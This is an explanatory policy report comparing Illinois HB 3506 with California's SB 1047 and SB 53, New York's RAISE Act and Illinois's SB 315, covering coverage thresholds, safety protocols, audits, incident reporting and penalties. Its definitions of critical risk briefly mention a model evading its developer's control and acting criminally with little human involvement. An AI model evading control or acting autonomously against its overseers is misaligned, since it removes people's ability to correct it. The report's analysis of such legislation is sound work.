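# Illinois HB 3506 compared with California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

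## What Illinois HB 3506 would have required, and how it stalled

Illinois House Bill 3506 would have regulated the companies that train the largest AI models. Each company would have had to publish and follow a plan for keeping its models from causing mass harm, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. State representative Daniel Didech introduced the bill in February 2025. It cleared one House committee but never came to a vote of the full House.

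These bills cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California's SB 53 and the laws based on it set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, while HB 3506 set its threshold in dollars. Such bills are a small part of state AI legislation. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* distinguishes AI safety bills, which put duties only on the developers of the most powerful models, from the many bills on algorithmic discrimination, which put duties on any organization that uses AI tools.

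These bills address rare but very large harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out largely by itself. In 2026 Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI Project, argued for regulation before Illinois lawmakers. He told them that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

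A safety protocol is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting such risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one voluntarily before 2025, and each could change or ignore its own. HB 3506 would have made these protocols compulsory and binding. Didech, a Democrat and attorney from Buffalo Grove, has represented District 59 in the Illinois House since January 2019, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel Didech* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Daniel Didech (D)*.

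### The bill as Didech introduced it

The first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, applied to any "developer", meaning a person or company that had trained a foundation model with computing power worth $100 million or more at the market price of cloud computing. A foundation model was one that learned from a broad data set, used self-supervision (learning by predicting missing pieces of the data, such as the next word) and could serve in a wide range of contexts. A company that met the threshold once stayed a developer permanently. The draft didn't specify the date at which to price the computing, which matters because $100 million buys more computing every year, so the size of model needed to meet the threshold rises.

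Nearly every duty in the bill depended on the term "critical risk". This meant a foreseeable and non-trivial risk that a developer's development, storage or deployment of a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to money or property. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
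- a cyberattack
- conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it, where the crime is one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- evasion of the control of the developer or user

The bill included "storage" because a model can do damage without going on sale, for instance if someone steals it. When a person caused the harm, the bill counted it against the developer only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". A poisoning would not count if the chatbot gave the poisoner only information available in any library.

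The protocol had 13 required parts. A developer had to state the thresholds at which it would consider a critical risk intolerable, justify them, and explain what it would do if a model passed one. It had to describe its tests, including how they accounted for people misusing or modifying a model or using it to create another. It also had to describe how it would decide whether to deploy a risky model, how it would protect its models from insiders and thieves, how well its safeguards worked, and what it would do if a disaster began. Some parts were qualified with "if any" or "if at all", so a developer asked to describe the role of financially disinterested outsiders, for example, could answer that they had none.

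So the bill specified which topics the protocol had to cover but let the company decide what to say about them. A developer could have set a very high threshold for intolerable risk and still met the requirement, as long as it justified the choice. But the bill also required developers to "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" the protocol, so a company that promised a test and then skipped it would have broken the law. A developer could still have changed its protocol at will, including any promises in it, and would have had 30 days after a material change took effect to publish the new wording.

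At least every 90 days, the developer also had to publish a report with the conclusions of any risk assessments made between 120 and 30 days earlier. If anything relevant had changed since the last report, it also had to assess, for each type of critical risk, the capabilities of whichever of its models would be most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not". This was one of the bill's more demanding requirements because it covered models that a company was using internally and had told nobody about. When a company released a model more dangerous than its existing ones, it had to explain how and why it had decided to release it and what protections it had added. It had to keep its test records for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests, and it could not knowingly make false or misleading statements in any of these documents.

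The bill would have let developers redact whatever was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have had to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely could, and keep an unredacted copy for five years for the state attorney general to inspect.

The bill would have required a developer to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" once a year, but it didn't define that phrase. The auditor would have reported on whether the company had followed its own protocol, where the protocol was too vague to determine compliance, and whether the company seemed to have misled the public or redacted too much. The company would have had to give the auditor access to its materials and publish the report within 90 days of its completion. Because the audit measured compliance with the company's own protocol, a developer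 that followed a weak protocol could have passed.

The bill would have extended the state's Whistleblower Act, except for its criminal penalties, to employees who told the attorney general about unreasonable or substantial critical risks. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and, at least once a quarter, pass every disclosure to directors and officers who had no conflict of interest. The bill defined "employee" to include contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on risk. That definition referred to "covered models", a term that appears nowhere else in the bill and is probably left over from California's SB 1047, one of the bills it was modeled on.

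The attorney general could have sued for a civil penalty of up to $1 million over breaches of the protocol, reporting and audit duties. That maximum is one percent of the computing spending that would have brought a company under the law, so the fine would have been a small cost for a frontier developer. Injunctions would have been the stronger tool. The attorney general could have sought one for any violation, and also where a developer's activities presented "an imminent threat of catastrophic harm to the public", apparently even if the developer had broken no other rule.

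That emergency power was the closest the bill came to stopping a release, because the bill had no general ban on deploying an unsafe model. It also set no deadline for reporting incidents. A developer would only have had to state in its protocol when it would report them and to whom. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the later state laws do require incident reports.

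### Section 35(c) and reasonable care

Most of the bill was indifferent to whether a protocol was any good. Section 35(c) was the main exception, and it worked through ordinary negligence law. Under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, people who suffer harm through someone else's carelessness can sue, and the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Section 35(c) listed four things that would be relevant when a court put that question to an AI developer about critical risks:

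1. the quality of its safety protocol and how far it adhered to it
2. whether its handling of critical risks was inferior, comparable or superior to that of other developers whose models might pose comparable risks
3. how responsibly it had informed the public of those risks
4. whether the benefit to society of what it did outweighed the risk

All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could still have lost a lawsuit despite following an excellent protocol, or won one despite having a poor protocol. In practice, this would have given companies a reason to write a good protocol, whereas the rest of the bill only required them to write one, because a thin document that satisfied the 13 headings might later have been evidence against the company that wrote it.

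The section created no new right to sue. It assumed that developers owe a duty of care and left the courts to decide how far that duty extends. The comparison with other developers would help little if the whole industry were careless. The fourth consideration could have favored defendants more than it first appears to, because the bill's opening findings describe several effects AI companies often cite, including lower consumer prices and better access for small businesses, as "important societal benefits".

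### How the two amendments changed it

Didech filed two replacement drafts, both titled *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). The committee adopted the first, dated March 18, but the House never adopted the second, dated April 8.

| | As introduced | Amendment 1 | Amendment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test (computing cost) | $100 million for one model, at any time | $5 million for one model, plus $100 million in total over the past 12 months | Same as Amendment 1 |
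| Loss of control | A separate route to critical risk | Something that testing must account for | Same as Amendment 1 |
| Regular public report | Every 90 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
| Yearly audit report | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer keeps it for five years; attorney general may inspect it |
| Retaliation against staff | Existing Whistleblower Act applies | Employees may also sue under the new act | Same, but contractors and advisors drop out of the definition of "employee" |

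Amendment 1 renamed the covered companies "large developers" and defined them by their recent spending. This change would have added a company that spent $100 million in a year across several mid-sized models, provided that at least one had cost $5 million, and removed a company that had trained one giant model years ago and then stopped. The amendment also specified which dates to use when pricing the computing, which the first version had not done.

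Removing loss of control from the list of routes was probably a smaller concession to industry than it sounds. The list still included conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it, which would cover most cases in which a model escaped its developer and killed more than 100 people. The gap would be disasters that involved nothing like intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Developers would also still have had to explain in their protocol, which now had 12 parts, how their tests allowed for a model evading control.

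Amendment 1 was tougher in other respects. Auditors would have had to bring in people with expertise in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of foundation models. Large developers with any employee in Illinois could not have stopped staff from going to the authorities about critical risk or punished them for it. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, back pay with 9 percent interest, legal costs, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, and a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee.

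Amendment 2 mostly loosened the bill's requirements. It halved the number of reports and let each one cover a period ending 60 days before publication instead of 30. It added customer and employee privacy to the grounds for redaction. It also replaced the protection for contractors and unpaid advisors with a narrower one, under which a developer could not sign a contract with them that barred them from telling the authorities about critical risk.

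The change to the audit mattered most. The report would no longer have been public, so researchers, journalists and rival companies would have learned nothing from it, and the attorney general would have seen it only on request. A damning audit could have stayed in a company's files for five years if nobody at the attorney general's office asked for it. This part of the draft shows signs of haste, since it still let auditors redact the report before publication even though it no longer required the report to be published.

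### The vote, the opposition and the missed deadline

The House sent the bill to its Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, and IT Committee, where Didech was vice-chair (Illinois General Assembly, *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee Hearing Details*, 2025). On March 20 the committee approved the amended bill 7–4, with one member not voting (Illinois General Assembly, *House Committee Roll Call*, 2025). All four opponents were Republicans. They evidently objected to this bill and not to AI legislation in general, since they voted the same day for another AI bill, to extend a state task force, which passed 12–0 (Open States, *Vote on HB 3646*, 2025).

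Miller (2025) reported in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor* that the tech industry and other business groups also opposed the bill. The committee advanced it despite their opposition, but only after the sponsor agreed to keep working on amendments. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce, one of the opponents, considered the bill a compliance problem and a threat to trade secrets.

The compliance complaint has some basis, since four public reports and an audit every year is real work. But the requirements would have applied to companies that spend $100 million on computing, and hardly any Illinois business does. The bill already allowed companies to redact trade secrets, though they would still have faced exposure from opening internal files to an outside auditor and publishing what the auditor wrote. Amendment 2 eased both complaints by requiring fewer reports and keeping the audit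 private. It looks like the product of the negotiations Didech had promised, though nothing on record ties its terms to any particular objector.

Supporters are harder to identify. The Secure AI Project backed a later Didech bill, HB 4705, in 2026, according to Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*, but this does not show that the group campaigned for HB 3506. The closest thing to Didech's own argument from 2025 is the bill's findings, which state that future models could help spread weapons of mass destruction and might cause serious harm "with limited human intervention".

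HB 3506 stalled because it missed a legislative deadline. The bill reached second reading on March 26 and stayed there, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025). Didech filed Amendment 2 on April 8, three days before the deadline for bills to pass their first chamber, according to IASB (2025), the state's association of school boards. Under the Illinois General Assembly's House rules, a bill that misses this deadline automatically returns to the Rules Committee with its pending amendments, unless the Speaker moves the deadline or the committee grants an exception. HB 3506 went back to the committee on April 11.

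No source explains why the bill never got its floor vote. The most likely reason is that negotiations were unfinished, since a full replacement draft appeared three days before the deadline, but Didech may also have lacked the votes, or the House leadership may not have wanted to spend time on it. Getting a bill out of the Rules Committee against the committee's wishes is close to impossible, because the sponsor needs signatures from three-fifths of each caucus, majority and minority, and every signer must be a sponsor of the bill. HB 3506 has only two sponsors. The second, Representative Matt Hanson, joined on January 21, 2026, and FastDemocracy's *HB 3506* (2025) still listed that as the last action in June 2026. Unless the House revives it, the bill dies when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

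Eight days after Hanson signed on, Didech filed HB 4705, which covered chatbot providers as well as frontier developers and again included outside audits, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026). Later that year he was the main House sponsor of SB 315, the audit law that Illinois did enact. Governing reported that the House voted 110–0 for it.

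## How SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ from the Illinois bill

Like the California and New York bills, HB 3506 required developers to publish a safety protocol, but it had no general ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, did have such a ban, as did the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban in March 2026, when it replaced the RAISE Act's text with one close to SB 53, which California had enacted in the meantime.

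Supporters of a ban can point to a gap in any law that enforces only a company's own promises. Under such a law, a developer could follow a weak protocol and legally release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Penalties after the fact would do little, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a company that would go bankrupt in the worst case has too little financial reason to prevent it. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that delays a risky model may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a ban binds both. Legislators don't have to specify the tests for a ban, because courts already decide in other fields whether people have taken unreasonable risks.

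The case for disclosure starts from the difficulty of measuring these risks. Without an agreed test for "unreasonable risk", a developer could not be sure before a release whether the release was legal, and a court might decide the question only after a disaster, when the risk would look obvious. Companies might therefore hold back useful models, especially open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify and which the developer cannot recall. A company can tell much more easily whether it has published a protocol and followed it. A disclosure law also makes voluntary promises enforceable and gives legislators evidence they would need to write a sensible ban later.

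### SB 1047 and the veto

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model (one trained further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

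Before training a model, a developer would have had to meet several requirements under SB 1047. It would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Open-weight developers would therefore not have had to switch off copies on other people's machines. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed it.

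Section 22603(c) would have banned developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of such a model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing the state's approval before release. Within 30 days of the first release, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement to the attorney general assessing the harms the model might cause. The attorney general could then have sued if the developer had judged badly.

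SB 1047's definition of critical harm gives some support to people who found the bill's ban too vague. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model with little human supervision. It did not specify a number for "mass casualties", and it included a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. HB 3506 set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and had no catch-all.

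Under SB 1047, the penalty for a violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that is $10 million and then $30 million, compared with a flat $1 million in HB 3506. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions and damages, including punitive damages. Developers could not have used contracts to shift this liability onto their customers. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

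HB 3506 clearly borrowed from SB 1047. Its second finding, on weapons of mass destruction, matches SB 1047's word for word, and its first differs only in replacing California with Illinois and wildfire forecasting with education. The stray phrase "covered models and covered model derivatives" comes from the definition of "employee" in SB 1047, which defined both terms. HB 3506 copied the end of that definition, including a reference to "critical harm", although its own term was "critical risk". Amendment 1 removed the leftover wording.

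HB 3506 dropped SB 1047's ban but adapted its list of considerations for judging reasonable care, including the words "relevant but not conclusive". In California, the list would have helped courts apply duties that the bill itself created, while in Illinois it would have guided them in ordinary negligence cases.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could create a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless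 of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contrasted the bill with others that responded to current risks, such as disinformation and threats to online privacy.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the industry's voluntary promises are unenforceable and seldom serve the public well. He argued that, with Congress paralyzed, the veto left the companies building the most powerful AI under no binding restrictions from American policymakers. His office's statement also noted that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the bill, but it leaves out the ban, which would have applied however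 good the policy was.

Wiener's point about enforcement is strong, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban, because a law requiring companies to keep their published commitments would also address it. He wrote that kind of law next, in SB 53.

### SB 53 and the California report

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to develop a regulatory framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He turned to researchers including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Wiener amended SB 53, which was already before the legislature, to follow its recommendations. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credits the group with "sound principles" and describes public reporting,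 whistleblower protection and incident reporting as ways to get evidence about the technology while avoiding burdens on smaller companies. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and comply with a safety protocol, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased models and the risks of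 using a model inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which HB 3506 did not require.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. HB 3506 would have required public reports every 90 days, including on the most dangerous unreleased models. Under SB 53, assessments of internal use go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public therefore learns about a model when it is released, which may be some time after the company began using it internally.

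SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours, but it defined safety incidents more broadly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) could have been reportable under SB 1047 if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whereas under SB 53 the theft itself is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a report is of little use as a warning.

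SB 53's definition of catastrophe has a lower casualty threshold than HB 3506's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, but it covers fewer kinds of cyberattack. The amended Illinois bill counted an attack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, while SB 53 counts one only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model as a hacking tool and did $2 billion of damage, the attack could meet the Illinois definition but not California's.

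SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and removed public disclosure of the assessments of internal use. Unlike HB 3506, SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to seek an injunction against a dangerous release.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to much of SB 53. It too covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the setting in which people use them. In its findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no release ban or shutdown requirement, and its penalties are much smaller, so the strictness of SB 1047 probably mattered more to the veto than its choice of models.

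### The two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a bill closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also counted models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Large developers had to publish a safety protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

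In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags. The comparison suits the release ban better than the rest of the bill. Seatbelt rules set a minimum standard for cars, whereas the duty to publish a safety protocol requires a developer to describe its own standard and follow it.

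Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after she and the legislature agreed to change it through a chapter amendment, a second bill that revises a law just signed. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They agreed to align the act with SB 53, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

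Her complaint had some merit. The June text did not define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards", and its list of possible safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That phrase could describe many harmless software errors, although an incident also had to show an increased risk of critical harm. But vagueness doesn't explain why the maximum penalty fell by 90 percent. Industry pressure may have contributed. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) refers to millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies. Federal officials were also pressing states not to regulate AI at all.

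The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed the release ban and adopted SB 53's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Its required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, apart from a small difference in wording. Unlike California, New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic.

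New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. California's deadline is much longer, at 15 days. But the amendment also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident, so developers will have to report fewer events than under the June text.

The RAISE Act's larger departure from SB 53 is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and large developers must pay for its work. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts, and it faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file. This registration requirement does not give the office power to refuse a model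 because it is dangerous. But because the office can add requirements without new legislation, New York's law could become stricter than California's over time.

### The five texts side by side

| | HB 3506, as amended in committee | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with one model costing $5 million and $100 million in total computing over 12 months | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or of a large fine-tuned version | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations; main duties only with revenue above $500 million | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or of a distilled version, with over $100 million spent on such models | Same as SB 53 |
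| Harm threshold | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Mass casualties (no number) or, for some routes, $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Release ban | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Publication | Protocol; risk report every 90 days | Protocol | Framework; report at each release | Protocol | Same as SB 53 |
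| Incident reporting | As the developer's protocol provides | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Stalled in the House, April 2025 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025; since replaced | Signed, March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

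### Which companies each test would reach

The coverage rules can apply to different companies, even though they look similar. Suppose Firm A has $200 million in revenue and spent $120 million on computing to train foundation models in the past year. Its largest training run cost $60 million and used 2 × 10^26 operations. Firm B has $1 billion in revenue, and its only training run was identical to Firm A's largest.

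The amended HB 3506 would have covered Firm A, because its $60 million model is above the $5 million minimum and its total of $120 million is above $100 million. The bill would not have covered Firm B, which also meets the $5 million minimum but has a total of only $60 million.

SB 53 reverses the result. Both firms are frontier developers, because 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds the threshold, but only Firm B has more than $500 million in revenue, so it alone must publish and follow a framework. Firm A must still publish the basic release report, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections, but the law's $1 million penalty does not apply to it. The final RAISE Act divides the two firms in the same way if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York.

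SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act would have covered neither firm, because both applied only if a single model cost more than $100 million. At these firms' prices, $100 million would buy about 3.3 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have been much harder to meet than the operations test. HB 3506 as introduced would not have covered either firm, for the same reason.

The Illinois test measures how much a company is spending on training, whatever its income. It would have covered a start-up that was training very large models on investors' money before it had much to sell. California's revenue test is meant to identify what the statute calls "well-resourced frontier developers", which can afford compliance staff. California's test exempts that start-up from the main duties even if its model is as dangerous as Firm B's.

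Falling computing prices would have weakened HB 3506's dollar test, but they bring more companies under SB 53, because its threshold is a fixed number of computing operations. SB 53's revenue threshold still keeps smaller companies out of the upper tier. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

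## Whether outside auditors should check the developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to follow their own safety protocols. A company that breaks its protocol has little reason to announce it, so these laws work only if someone else can find out. California and New York rely mostly on regulators, employees and attentive readers to detect violations. Only Illinois requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028.

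### How the audit requirement reached Illinois law

Legislators had tried to require audits several times before. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026. According to Inside Global Tech, the auditor would have certified a report that listed any noncompliance and recommended improvements. Newsom vetoed the bill, and HB 3506 stalled in Illinois the following April.

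SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 and lost it by September. On July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly audits and approved the bill 9–0 despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have measured whether each company followed its own protocol, starting in 2030. The committee explained that the delay would give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Its next analysis listed the removal of the requirement first among changes that answered opponents' concerns.

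Advocates wanted audits in both California and New York, but neither state's final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Didech tried again in January 2026 with Illinois HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Its definitions closely follow SB 53's, but its audit section repeats most of HB 3506's Amendment 2, including the undefined "reputable third-party auditor" and the private report that the attorney general could read on request. The bill was also stricter than SB 53 because it would have banned large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

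The audit requirement passed in a different bill, SB 315, which had been idle in the Senate since April 2025. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text. The Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, and Didech took over as chief House sponsor the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House passed it 110–0 six days later.

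In 2025, four Republicans voted against HB 3506 in committee. The House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, later signed on as a chief co-sponsor of SB 315, and only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Industry support probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, and most of its duties already applied to them in California.

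### What SB 315 requires

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit requirement to the same large developers that SB 53 covers, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act on safety protocols, transparency reports and misleading statements. That section requires a developer to follow its own protocol, so the auditor has to check whether it did. Incident reporting comes under another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its safety incidents to the state.

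An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know the technical side of frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. The act also does not define "financial interest", which could matter for large accounting firms that sell consulting to the companies they would audit.

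The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary to conduct the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises without making copies or taking notes. Those restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they could make it harder for the auditor to document a finding. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers may be able to tell if access was poor.

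The report must also explain any "material deviations" from the act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

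Those redactions also limit what state officials can see. This makes SB 315 weaker than every version of HB 3506, all of which would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report. SB 315's own first draft was also stronger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have let officials see the report with only the redactions that federal law required. The final act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests but gives officials no express right to obtain one.

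The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers can be penalized for failing to get an audit as well as for breaking a protocol, and only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so such a company may worry more about bad publicity from a critical audit.

Like HB 3506, SB 315 requires a yearly audit and gives the auditor access to whatever materials it reasonably needs. It also requires a published report, as the first two versions of HB 3506 did. SB 315's size thresholds, the ten topics a protocol must cover and the reports at each release match those in SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the penalties follow New York's structure.

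SB 315's audit clause reads more like SB 1047's than HB 3506's. Both SB 315 and SB 1047 call for "an independent audit of compliance" and a certified report with recommendations, though this doesn't prove that SB 315's drafters worked from SB 1047. HB 3506 included a useful requirement that the auditor point out any promise too vague to check. SB 315 has no such requirement, although vague wording is one of the easiest ways for a company to avoid breaking its protocol.

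### The objections and the replies

The case for audits is that companies otherwise judge their own compliance. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the requirement, has said that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to the blog anintent. SB 53 partly addresses this by banning misleading statements and protecting employees who report violations. But the ban may not cover a lapse that the company never mentions. Whistleblowing depends on an employee who knows about the lapse and is willing to risk a career to report it, whereas an auditor has to check even if nobody complains.

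Ninia Linero, a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected at a Senate committee that the auditors would be private actors making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026).

Linero has a point about some of the work. Auditors can establish as fact whether a company ran a test, but they have to use judgment to decide whether it "substantially complied" with a promise to apply adequate safeguards. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which helps little if nobody has agreed on what those standards mean for AI safety. Still, without an audit, the company makes the same subjective judgments about itself. The lack of standards seems a better argument for writing some, or for registering auditors, than for doing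 without audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a bill that would make AI auditors register with the state before they carry out any audit that state law requires.

Senate Republican leader John Curran complained on May 13 that the bill did nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI. His criticism was fair, because the draft before him required only that auditors follow best practices. Six days later, Edly-Allen filed a rewrite, the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which added the rules on competence, financial interests and disclosure of conflicts. It also delayed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028.

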